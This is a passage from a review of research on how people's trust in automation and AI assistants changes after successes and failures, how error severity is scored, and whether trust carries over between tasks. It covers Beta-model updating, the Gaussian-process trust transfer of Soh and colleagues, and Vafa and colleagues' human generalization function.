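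In this equation, the smallest fault immediately lowers trust by 0.7 points and the largest by 3.0. A ten-percentage-point fall in performance lowers it by a further 0.6. The terms for the previous trial carry the effect into later trials, consistent with Lee's (1992) finding in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effects of faults were spread over several trials.

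The model also handles an outcome with two dimensions, because it takes the fault and the plant's performance as separate inputs. An operator may maintain the plant's output despite a faulty pump and still trust the pump less. Muir and Moray later found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the whole system's performance. A model that scored only the final product would not capture this loss of trust.

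The Beta model made better predictions than Lee and Moray's model in Guo and Yang's comparison. This is not evidence against graded measures, because Guo and Yang ran Lee and Moray's model without the kind of information that made it graded.

Grading faults took some judgment even in the plant. Under the codes, an increase from a 15 to a 20 percent fault has the same effect as an increase from 20 to 30 percent. When Raeth and Reising adapted the model for fighter pilots, they assigned code 5 to complete failure. As a result, going from a 35 percent fault to a total breakdown reduces trust no more than going from 30 to 35 percent. Lee advised them to assign code 5 to a 45 percent fault instead, which was closer to the original data. They kept code 5 for complete failure so that the scale could include it, and acknowledged that no experiment supported this choice.

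### Measuring the quality of an answer

Lee and Moray chose the size of each fault, and their operators could watch the affected values change. A person reading an AI-written summary of a contract has no comparable display of the summary's errors, and neither does a researcher modeling that person's trust. The closest substitute is another language model that grades the summary.

Such judges grade some dimensions much better than others. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs on pairs of AI-written clinical notes, each made up of a sound note and a damaged copy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when content had been added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when content was missing. The best design reached only 0.68 even when the missing facts were critical. A trust model that relied on these grades would register most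 false statements but treat many incomplete notes as complete.

Automated judges may also weigh errors differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people and language models rated the same 64 items. When the items combined text and images, people's ratings for colour errors and age errors differed by 20 points, while those from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, differed by only 2.

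Human graders can do better, at a cost, and their scores show that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) compared 21 open-weight language models on 10,000 questions and scored each response from 0 to 4 for the severity of its errors. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different distributions of severity, according to scores based on human consensus. If w_f is the same for every failure, the Beta model predicts nearly the same eventual trust in both models in such a pair, even if one mostly makes minor slips and the other invents things.

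Even a perfect measure of answer quality would not fully predict trust, because users respond to the quality they perceive. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two responses to the same query, one objectively better than the other, and asked which they found more trustworthy. People's choices did not always match the objective ranking. Lee and Moray's approach therefore transfers only in part. Its separate, graded terms suit language models well, but a modeller would have to set their values using users' judgments of each answer, or estimates of those judgments.

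### How users respond to errors

Interviews and surveys can at least show how users describe their own reactions. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) studied hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Its online survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and had four multiple-choice and eleven open questions. Of the 192 people recruited through the researchers' university, LinkedIn and email, nearly all were in Germany or Switzerland, and 187 used language models.

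Forty-nine percent of the users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small loss of trust, and 31 percent reported a large one. Some said they had gone back to ordinary web searches or now used ChatGPT only as a supporting tool. Another user had become suspicious but used it as much as before.

The 49 percent could still fit the Beta model, in which every failure lowers trust. A user with long experience would lose so little trust after one more failure that they might well report no change. Others may have expected errors, or may not have counted a hallucination as a failure for their purposes. One respondent trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter, but put their trust at 70 to 80 percent when it had to be correct. For this person, an answer with one false claim might count as a success in casual conversation but a failure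 in a university essay.

The survey measured remembered changes at a single point in time, and it caused some of the losses itself. A few respondents first learned about hallucinations from an example in the questionnaire. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This respondent had begun to doubt old successes without experiencing a new failure at the task. The Beta model cannot represent such a change, because its totals only grow. If a user at α = 16 and β = 4 stopped counting their ten recorded successes, trust would fall from 0.80 to 0.60 without any new use of the system.

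*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) varied the severity of hallucinations and found that minor ones fooled people more easily than major ones. Severity can therefore affect trust in two ways, since users are more likely to notice a serious error and may also lose more trust when they do.

The kind of error also matters, and a single severity scale might not capture its effects. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people how they would react if a chatbot produced a biased answer, a hallucination or a factual mistake. Their ratings of how severely they would react did not differ significantly between the three (p = 0.08), but their willingness to trust the chatbot's next answer did (p = 0.002). The encounters were imagined, and people may be more or less forgiving when they need the answer.

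In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiment on partly flawed answers. They showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short description of a social situation, along with a language model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the reasoning behind it. The reasoning was either clean or contained one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

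| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

A missing step reduced trust much less than an invented detail did. It was also much harder to notice, as it was for the automated judges of clinical notes. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six models, so users are least likely to record the most common errors as failures.

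The experiment is a limited test of severity. It varied the type of flaw but not how much harm it could do, and it used moral questions, where people may reasonably disagree with any verdict. Participants also had to say whether there was an error before they rated their trust, which may have made them more critical than in ordinary use.

### The case for a binary outcome

Some researchers still have good reason to prefer two outcomes, because the user eventually acts on an answer or doesn't, even when it is only partly right. A model built to predict that behaviour may not need finer categories. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), for example, measures reliance by how often participants accept an AI-generated answer as correct.

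Park and colleagues' results give this view some support. Participants who reported a planted flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, and those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean reasoning. If trust depended only on noticing, with everyone who noticed any flaw giving 1.99 and everyone else giving 3.12, the average ratings would be 2.67 for missing steps, 2.34 for contradictions and 2.37 for invented details. The actual averages were 2.86, 2.33 and 2.22. Whether people noticed a flaw therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap in trust between missing steps and the other two flaws. The rest may reflect how serious people thought each flaw was, or it may be chance.

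Trust also correlated strongly with agreement with the final verdict (0.82), which suggests that many people judged the answer by its conclusion. But they rated their agreement on a seven-point scale and could not edit the verdict or accept only part of it.

People can edit much of what they ask language models to write. Suppose a manager asks for a 400-word reply to a complaint, rewrites 300 words and sends the result. If only the final decision to accept or reject the draft counts, this is a success, and the manager's trust rises from 0.60 to 0.64. A colleague who deletes an identical draft but copies the same 100 words into a new document has rejected it, and the colleague's trust falls to 0.46. If the draft were instead scored by the quarter that each of them kept, trust would be 0.50 for both.

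The share of words kept is not a reliable measure either. The manager may have rewritten a perfectly good draft to sound more like themselves, so heavy editing is little evidence of the assistant's competence. Or they may have changed only one figure, keeping nearly all of a draft whose error would have led to a lawsuit. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents had ChatGPT shorten and rearrange their own texts, and if they disliked the result, they discarded it or used only parts. That person did not think hallucinations were much of a risk in this use, so even discarding a text might not have reduced their trust in the system's facts.

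The defence therefore works best for tasks that end in a clear test, such as a program that must run or a form that a website must accept. For a draft, the final decision shows whether the user relied on the system, but not most of what they learned about it while editing. Researchers may not know the decision either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat logs show what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. If the manager works on the letter in a word processor, the chat log will look the same whether they send the draft unchanged, rewrite most of it or throw it away.

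## Whether one trust value can cover many tasks

A modeller who has settled how to score an answer must still choose which trust total to add the score to. For example, if a general-purpose assistant edits a letter well and then gets a tax rule wrong, the modeller has to decide whether the tax mistake should lower the user's trust in its letter editing.

### Three ways to extend a single-task model

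The simplest extension keeps the Beta model's single pair of totals and uses one trust value for every task. It therefore predicts that trust does not change when the user moves to a new task.

A modeller can instead keep a separate trust value for each task, with its own α and β. Trust in the assistant on a new task then starts at that task's initial value, regardless of how well it has done on other tasks.

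The remaining option is a trust function, which takes a description of a task and returns the user's trust in the system for that task. Experience with one task affects trust in other tasks according to how similar they are. In a simple version built on the Beta model, an outcome on one task also adds s times its usual weight to the totals of another, where s is the similarity of the two tasks, from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to a single shared value if s is 1 for every pair of tasks, and to separate values if s is 0 for every pair.

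Suppose the user from the earlier examples (α = 6, β = 4, weights of 1 and 3) starts with the same totals for every task, and the assistant then edits ten letters well. The user's trust in its letter editing rises to 0.80 under all three extensions. Editing a speech has a similarity of 0.9 to editing a letter, and answering a tax question has a similarity of 0.3.

| Extension | Trust in editing a speech | Trust in a tax answer | Trust in editing letters after one wrong tax answer |
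|---|---|---|---|
| Shared value | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Separate values | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Trust function | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

A single trust value cannot be well calibrated when a system is much better at some tasks than at others. If an assistant gets 90 percent of letters and 30 percent of academic references right, and a user who weighs successes and failures equally asks for both equally often, the user's trust in each settles at 0.60. The user undertrusts the letters and overtrusts the references. If the user later asks for more references, trust in the letters falls, even though the assistant edits them as well as before.

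Separate values for each task avoid this, but the model then has no estimate of trust for tasks the user has never tried, and with an assistant there will always be many of those. The modeller also has to decide what counts as one task, for example whether writing a cover letter and writing a letter of complaint are the same task. A trust function avoids that decision but needs a measure of task similarity that matches the user's own judgment.

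### How trust in a robot spreads between tasks

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied how trust transfers between tasks in 32 people. In the household part, participants watched a real robot pick up objects or navigate a mock studio apartment. In the driving part, they sat in a virtual-reality car that parked itself or handled junctions, roundabouts and lane merges. Each part had 12 tasks, which participants sorted by category and difficulty.

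Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the machine to do three tasks. They then watched it either succeed or fail at both of two other tasks of the same category and difficulty. The failures were mild, such as not grasping an object or stopping short of a parking space. Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted the machine to do the two tasks they had just watched, and re-rated their trust for the original three.

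With the household robot, participants' trust in a task from the same category as the one they had watched differed from their trust in the watched task by an average of 0.28 points. For a task from the other category, the average difference was 1.78 points. The demonstrations still changed trust in the other category, but by less than in the same category. A single trust value shared by all tasks can't explain the 1.78-point difference, but the tasks can't have entirely separate values either, because demonstrations in one category changed trust in the other.

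Difficulty also affected how far trust carried over. Among participants who saw the car succeed, trust in an easier manoeuvre differed by 1.25 points from trust in the one they had watched, while trust in a harder manoeuvre differed by 2.43 points. Someone who has seen a car reverse into a tight space expects it to manage an empty car park, but the opposite inference is weaker.

Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about their general trust in the machine. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstrations, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks from the other category. A single overall score therefore mostly reflected the kind of task participants had just seen.

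### How a Gaussian process spreads an update

Soh and colleagues built several models based on these findings. The most transparent one uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for learning a whole function from a few observations.

The model begins with a short description of each task, such as "pick and place a glass cup". It replaces each word with a list of 50 numbers that reflects how people use the word, and averages the lists. It then places each task as a point in a space of three dimensions, which the researchers fitted to participants' ratings so that tasks people treat alike lie close together. The similarity of two tasks depends on the distance d between their points:

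similarity = exp(−d²)

It is 1 for identical tasks and approaches 0 for distant ones.

Every task also has a hidden score, which can be any number, and the model converts it into trust between 0 and 1. The user is uncertain about all the scores at first. In the Gaussian process, the more similar two tasks are, the more strongly their scores correlate. When the user sees a success, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence) raises the expected score for that task, and raises the expected score for every other task by the same amount multiplied by its similarity to that task. A failure lowers the expected scores in the same way.

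For example, suppose trust starts at 0.50 for every task, and the initial uncertainty about the scores and the noise in the outcomes both have a variance of 1. If the robot picks up a bottle, trust in its handling of bottles rises to 0.67. Trust rises to 0.63 for a task with a similarity of 0.8, perhaps picking up a can, and to 0.53 for a task with a similarity of 0.2, perhaps following a person across the room. Later observations change trust less if they resemble earlier ones, because the user already has most of the information they provide.

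In this basic form, the model can't reproduce the effect of difficulty. Similarity between tasks is the same in both directions, so a success on an easy task raises trust in a hard one as much as the reverse. Soh and colleagues tried two remedies. One gives each task its own starting score, which can be lower for tasks that look hard. The other adds a few imagined successes and failures from before the experiment. The researchers also fitted the positions of these imagined outcomes in the task space to the data.

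They also built a neural network that learns its own rule for updating trust, without assuming that people follow Bayes' rule. A hybrid model keeps the Gaussian process with imagined experience and adds a learned correction to each update.

### How the multi-task models performed

The researchers compared these models with a linear Gaussian model, which keeps one trust value for all tasks, and with a model in which trust never changes. They tested predictions first for people and then for tasks whose data they had left out. The figures below are average errors on a trust scale from 0 to 1.

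| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| Shared value | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Basic Gaussian process | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Gaussian process with imagined experience | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
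| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The hybrid had the smallest error in every column. Its advantage over the shared value ranged from 13 percent for new people in the household part to 27 percent for new driving tasks. But the basic Gaussian process, which only spreads experience by similarity, matched the shared value for new people in the driving part. Much of the improvement there came from allowing trust to differ between tasks before the demonstrations. The test also included ratings from before the demonstrations, which favours models that get the starting levels right. *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks* (2019), a shorter account of the same research, cautions that a model with starting levels for difficulty is more flexible because it has more parameters.

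The comparison did not include a model with separate trust values for different tasks. Each person also updated their trust only once, after two demonstrations with the same result, so the comparison can't show how trust develops when a machine does well at one task and badly at another.

Measuring task similarity from words can also produce poor predictions of trust. After one success at navigation and one failure at picking up a lemon, the trained model predicted trust of 0.86 in the robot's ability to go to the table and 0.61 in its ability to pick up a banana. Both predictions are reasonable, but the model also predicted trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to "navigate to the moon". A model of trust in an assistant could make the same kind of mistake with "summarise this contract" and "summarise the risks in this contract", which share most of their words but may seem very different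 to a lawyer.

### Beliefs about one assistant on three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked trust over a longer series of outcomes. In their study, 240 adults in the United States each completed ten trials of each of three tasks, 7,200 trials in total, with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The tasks were judging whether a sentence was grammatically correct, planning a day's travel under several constraints, and answering questions about pictures.

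The researchers had written the assistant's answers in advance. It was right on 30 percent of the grammar questions, 60 percent of the travel plans and 90 percent of the picture questions. Participants did the tasks in one of six orders, chosen at random.

Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next answer right and how confident they were in their own ability. On each trial they chose to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer next to the assistant's and gave both ratings again. Because of this feedback, the results apply most directly to situations where people find out whether an answer was right.

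The three extensions make different predictions about how much trust carries over from one task to the next. With a shared value, a participant whose trust is ten points higher than another's at the end of one task should start the next task ten points higher too. With separate values, the difference at the start of the next task should be zero. A trust function allows any difference in between.

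The measured difference was about three points. In the main analysis, each extra point of belief at the end of one task was associated with 0.30 extra points at the start of the next, compared with 0.43 in a simpler regression. Suppose one participant finishes the first task believing that the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, another finishes it at 40 percent, and both go on to travel planning. The main analysis predicts that the gap between them will shrink from 40 points to about 12 (0.30 × 40) at the start of the new task, and the simpler one predicts a gap of about 17.

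### How much of this is carry-over

Some of the remaining difference may be unrelated to the previous task, because a generally trusting person will tend to give high numbers both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues measured people's general tendency to trust with a questionnaire, and each extra point on its five-point scale was associated with starting beliefs 8.4 points higher. The main analysis partly accounts for stable differences between people, but the simpler regression does not.

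An analysis in the appendix compares each participant only with themselves, and the coefficient falls to 0.04, which is not significantly different from zero. At face value, this would mean that nearly all the apparent carry-over comes from differences between the people giving the ratings.

However, this analysis is likely to underestimate carry-over, because each participant moves between tasks only twice. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high estimate will tend to finish it high, then return to their usual level at the start of the third. This drop lowers the coefficient even if beliefs carry over.

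The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. One analysis used the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task instead of the participant's belief. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised the participant's starting belief on the next task by 0.088 points. Someone who had just done the picture questions would therefore start travel planning with a belief about five points higher than someone who had just done grammar. Because the order was random, a generally trusting personality can't explain this difference.

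Some experience therefore does carry over, though five points is a small effect for a 60-point difference in accuracy. The implied carry-over coefficient depends on how far apart participants' beliefs were by the end of those two tasks. It would be about 0.18 for a 30-point gap in beliefs and 0.35 for a 15-point gap.

Biswas and colleagues did not measure how similar participants thought the tasks were, so their experiment can't show whether experience with one task affects trust more on similar tasks than on dissimilar ones, as a trust function predicts. They also fixed the assistant's accuracy for each task. Grammar was always the task with the unreliable assistant, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bad results from the effect of having just done grammar.

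### Learning within a task, and the choice to delegate

Within each task, Biswas and colleagues compared participants' changes in belief with Bayes' rule. Before the first trial, they asked participants what they would believe if the assistant's next answer was right, and if it was wrong. These replies show how firmly a person holds their starting belief. The researchers used them to calculate α and β for a Beta model that gives each success and each failure a weight of 1, and treated that model's updates as the rational ones.

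After seeing real outcomes, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only by about half as much as their replies to hypothetical questions had implied (the coefficient was 0.52). For someone who starts at α = 6 and β = 4, a correct answer should raise belief from 60 to about 64 percent by this benchmark, but a typical participant would have moved to about 62. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because careless replies to the hypothetical questions make the benchmark noisy, which pulls the coefficient towards zero. The coefficient stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 under stricter and looser rules for discarding implausible replies.

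Slow updating is not a serious problem for the Beta model, because halving both weights roughly halves each early change in trust without changing the level where trust eventually settles.

Participants' beliefs also predicted whether they delegated. In an analysis that included both ratings, the odds of delegating were about 1.21 times as high when belief in the assistant was ten points higher, and about 0.86 times as high when self-confidence was ten points higher. If someone had a 50 percent chance of delegating, the first difference would raise it to about 55 percent and the second would lower it to about 46 percent.

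Participants with the same level of belief were still more likely to delegate a picture question than a grammar question. The odds were about 3.2 times as high in an analysis that did not include self-confidence. Beliefs also affected delegation less on the picture questions, where participants already delegated often. So even a model that predicted trust perfectly for each task would need an additional rule for each task to predict reliance.

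### Would a rational user start afresh?

Biswas and colleagues treat carry-over as irrational. They argue that an assistant's accuracy varies between tasks, so a rational user should set aside what they learned about its grammar when judging its travel plans. The coefficient for a rational user would then be zero. Biswas and colleagues found a positive coefficient, which they call "belief inertia".

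This benchmark is too strict, because the same system does all three tasks. A user who knows little about the system can reasonably take its grammar as evidence of how well its developers built it. Suppose the user expects an assistant to be right m percent of the time on a typical task, and thinks that accuracy on one task correlates with accuracy on another at ρ. If the relationship is linear and the user expects the same average and spread on both tasks, then after the first task a rational user should start the second at

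starting belief = m + ρ·(final belief on the first task − m)

The rational coefficient is therefore ρ, which is zero only for someone who thinks skill at one task does not predict skill at another. With m at 60 and ρ at 0.3, a user who finishes the first task at 80 should start the second at 66, and a user who finishes at 40 should start at 54. The gap is 12 points, the same as in the main analysis.

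Soh and colleagues' Gaussian process, which they call a rational model, works this way. Bayes' rule itself spreads experience from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues apply the same rule but reach the opposite conclusion about whether experience carries over, because they assume that a rational person would see the tasks as unrelated, while Soh and colleagues assume that people see them as related.

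Participants could not have known at the start whether the accuracies in the experiment were connected. Biswas and colleagues could reply that the accuracies were unconnected, so carry-over made participants' estimates worse. The rational estimate also depends on what participants know about the design. Someone who knew that the three accuracies were 30, 60 and 90 percent, but not which task had which, should expect a good first task to be followed by a worse second one.

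A coefficient of 0.30 is compatible with a sensible inference, with a failure to adjust, or with a mixture of the two. Researchers could separate them by collecting other data:

- Before the first task, they could ask participants how many travel plans out of ten they would expect an assistant to get right if it had judged three sentences out of ten correctly, and how many if it had judged nine correctly. The answers give each participant's own ρ. Carry-over above that level would be evidence of inertia.
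- They could tell half the participants that an unrelated system will handle the next task. A rational user should then carry over much less, although perhaps still something, since the first system may be a guide to AI in general. Someone who is simply slow to move away from the last number they gave would carry over just as much.
- They could look at the third task separately. A rational user who knows two earlier tasks equally well, and considers all three equally related, should give both the same weight (about 0.23 each if ρ is 0.3). Inertia would give most of the weight to the more recent task. A user who has just seen the assistant do well at one task and badly at another also has reason to lower ρ and carry over less.

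Biswas and colleagues' data could already help with the last of these, because every participant completed three tasks. But in their published analyses, they estimate a single coefficient for both the move to the second task and the move to the third.

Whether trust carries over between tasks through inference or inertia matters less for predicting trust than for deciding whether users need correcting, because both explanations call for a model with partial carry-over. But they lead to different predictions when circumstances change. For example, a label stating that a different model handles medical questions should reduce carry-over if it is an inference, but may do little if it is inertia.

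### Trust in different uses of a familiar assistant

Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment had never used the assistant, and their starting beliefs hardly depended on which task came next once the analysis controlled for their previous belief. People who already use an assistant can also draw on their experience with it. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 University of Edinburgh students, two thirds of them in computer science, to rate their trust in ChatGPT for 11 uses on a scale from 1 to 5.

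Average trust was highest for summarising (3.05), explaining (3.02) and coding (3.01). It was lowest for entertainment (2.22) and finding sources (2.19), where ChatGPT was known to invent references. One computer science student trusted ChatGPT for debugging "because either it gets it right or I still have the bug", so being able to see whether the fix worked was a reason for this student to trust it.

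The students also rated their overall trust in ChatGPT, averaging about 3.2, higher than the average for any of the 11 uses. The two scales were worded slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but the overall rating does not look like an average of the separate ones. It also predicted them poorly, correlating significantly with trust for only three uses: finding sources (0.31), solving problems (0.24) and gathering information (0.23). For summarising, the correlation was −0.04. Only the correlation for finding sources remains significant after a standard correction for testing 11 correlations.

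These results are hard to reconcile with one trust value shared across tasks, which should make people with high overall trust more trusting in every use. They don't support completely separate values either, because the survey did not follow anyone from one task to another. Single ratings are also noisy, and many students rated uses they had never tried.

Users may distinguish between tasks for reasons other than accuracy. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an agent that can work with files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. Trust was lowest, at 3.10 out of 5, when the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. This was also the task for which participants most wanted the agent to ask for approval first (4.65 out of 5). Trust did not drop similarly when the agent checked that an assignment was ready to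 submit, although that task had higher stakes.

Pochampally and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a sent email can't be taken back and is seen by other people. Participants were unhappy when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result as successful. The sample was small, and only one task involved sending anything, so other features of that task may explain the low rating. Still, the finding suggests that a trust function for agents should depend on what an action would do, as well as on the subject and difficulty of the task. Two emails can take the same skill to write but be very different tasks for the user if the agent saves one as a draft and sends the other.

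### What a single-factor scale measures

The best apparent support for a single value comes from a questionnaire in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* (Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 752 people in the United Kingdom gave scores from 0 to 10 to eight statements about the language model they used most. The statements covered, for example, whether they trusted it to give accurate information, protect their data and avoid harmful content.

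Yankouskaya and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying attitudes behind many answers. They found one factor, which accounted for 64 percent of the variation in half of the sample, and confirmed the single-factor structure in the other half. People who thought their assistant was accurate also tended to think it was fair, safe and lawful. The researchers therefore recommend adding the ratings into an overall score and looking at individual items when more detail is needed.

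But the eight items describe qualities of the assistant, so the result does not show that people trust it equally for different tasks. Even a questionnaire about specific tasks could produce one factor when a single value predicts trust in each task poorly. For example, if every user rated their trust in ChatGPT's references exactly two points below their trust in its summaries, the two ratings would correlate perfectly, but a single value for each user would be wrong for at least one of the tasks.

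Findings differ on whether even the qualities form a single attitude. De Duro et al. (2025) designed a different questionnaire on trust in language models around the distinction between trust based on judgment and trust based on feeling. They tested it with 1,000 people in the United States and found two factors.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) also argue that an overall score can hide differences, since a user may think an assistant is competent without believing that it acts in their interests. In their experiment, 270 Reddit users saw an assistant that displayed either one function or three next to a post. Those who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more, but the number of functions had no reliable effect on how competent, principled or well-meaning users judged it to be. Learning that a system handles several tasks may therefore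 have little effect on trust until users see how well it performs them.

One of the eight items in Yankouskaya and colleagues' questionnaire is about whether the assistant will perform well across different topics and situations. It received the highest average rating, 7.9 out of 10. All the participants used their assistant almost daily or relied on it heavily, and people tend to keep using a tool for the things it does well. The high rating might therefore mean that they trust it for everything, or only that they were thinking of the topics they usually bring to it.

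## What one success or failure tells users about other tasks

The Beta model gives every failure the same weight, w_f. This is a reasonable simplification for a detector that does one job, because one missed intruder is much like another. But an assistant may fail at tasks as different as adding up a restaurant bill and finding a gap in a mathematical proof. Most people can add up a bill, so they take that failure as a sign that the assistant is bad with numbers, but they learn little when it misses a gap that few of them could have found.

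Yang and colleagues' picture-memory experiment used a single task, but the effect of advice on trust still depended partly on whether participants could do the trial alone. They may have expected more of the aid on pictures they recognised easily themselves.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude about one question from a language model's answer to another. They call this the human generalization function and write it as

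b(x | x′, f)

After a person sees model f's answer to question x′, they hold some belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, that f will answer question x correctly. If this number is the same as before they saw the answer to x′, they learned nothing from it about whether f will answer x correctly.

Vafa and colleagues drew 16,347 questions from two collections of tests for language models. The questions cover 79 tasks, from law to tracking who is playing where in a football team. Online participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey did not name the model.

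In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers did not change people's beliefs about the other question, which is further evidence against using one trust value for every task. To find pairs that were likely to change beliefs, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, and drew most of their later pairs from the ones it ranked highest. They collected 18,972 judgments in all.

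The researchers then compared several ways of predicting whether a belief would change, using 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people. The score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

| Predictor | Information used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | Whether the last answer was right | 0.599 |
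| Simple regression | The same, and whether both questions came from the same task | 0.688 |
| GPT-4, shown ten examples | Text of both questions, and whether the last answer was right | 0.640 |
| Llama-2 (13B), trained on the survey | The same | 0.787 |
| BERT, trained on the survey | The same | 0.812 |

The predictor in the first row has all the information that a single-task trust model receives, and it does only a little better than guessing. Knowing whether the questions share a task helps, but mainly after right answers, where the score is 0.680. After wrong answers it is only 0.556, compared with 0.775 for BERT, so a shared task is a poor guide to how far a failure's effect extends to other questions.

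The comparison may overstate BERT's performance. Vafa and colleagues chose the test pairs from the top and bottom 1 percent of the rankings BERT had produced during the survey, which made the two groups easier for BERT to separate. The scores also measure only how well a model predicts whether a belief changed, but a trust model has to predict how much it changed.

BERT's predictions for random pairs of questions suggest that people generalize more from failures than from successes. The average predicted chance that an answer would change a belief about another question was 46 percent for a wrong answer and 32 percent for a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colours was unlikely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was likely to. A trust function that generalizes from every outcome according to a fixed similarity between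 tasks cannot reproduce this difference, because the two questions are equally similar whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Why a more capable model can do worse

People decide which questions to ask a model partly by generalizing from its earlier answers, so its accuracy in use depends on whether they generalize correctly. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. Model B also answers every arithmetic question correctly and can do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first.

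After a few questions, a user correctly concludes that A can do only arithmetic. From then on the user asks A only arithmetic questions, and A gets them all right. The same user sees B solve a problem in multivariable calculus and concludes that it can do all of mathematics, as a person with that skill probably could. If the user then asks B the same number of questions of each of the three kinds, B gets two thirds of them right.

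Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models, all now old. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each model and compared those beliefs with the model's answers. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people are confident in the model's right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. For a user who will rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a small model from 2023, scored lowest, at 0.466. For a user who requires 99 percent confidence, GPT-4 scored lower than Alpaca, at 0.379 compared with 0.392.

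The reversal is small, and it shows that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than those of much weaker models. It does not show that a cautious user would have got more wrong answers from GPT-4, because the score does not improve when a model makes fewer mistakes. At the 99 percent setting, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the model's wrong answers. Both models scored near 0.38, which means that people would still give those answers a little over a 60 percent chance of being right.

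### Judging a machine by human difficulty

To explain how people generalize, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people assess AI as they would a student. In this "ability model", the chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with the system's ability θ and falls with the task's difficulty δ. The user knows the difficulty and tries to work out the ability.

The ability model has one further condition, which makes some outcomes more informative than others. A success on a hard task must be stronger evidence of high ability than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy task must be stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. (The inequality that Dreyfuss and Raux print for failures points the other way, but their predictions, and the logistic curves they cite as an example, need this version.)

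Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would succeed at 98 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, and a weak system at 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones. Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs after one outcome.

| Outcome | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | New belief that the system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy task | 98% | 80% | 55% |
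| Success on a hard task | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Failure on a hard task | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Failure on an easy task | 2% | 20% | 9% |

This reasoning is sound if the user knows which tasks are hard for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people substitute what is hard for humans, which they call human projection:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ·(difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ)·(actual difficulty for AI)

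λ runs from 0, for someone who ignores how hard tasks are for humans, to 1, for someone who relies on that difficulty completely. In the derivation, λ is larger when people have less reliable information about what AI can do.

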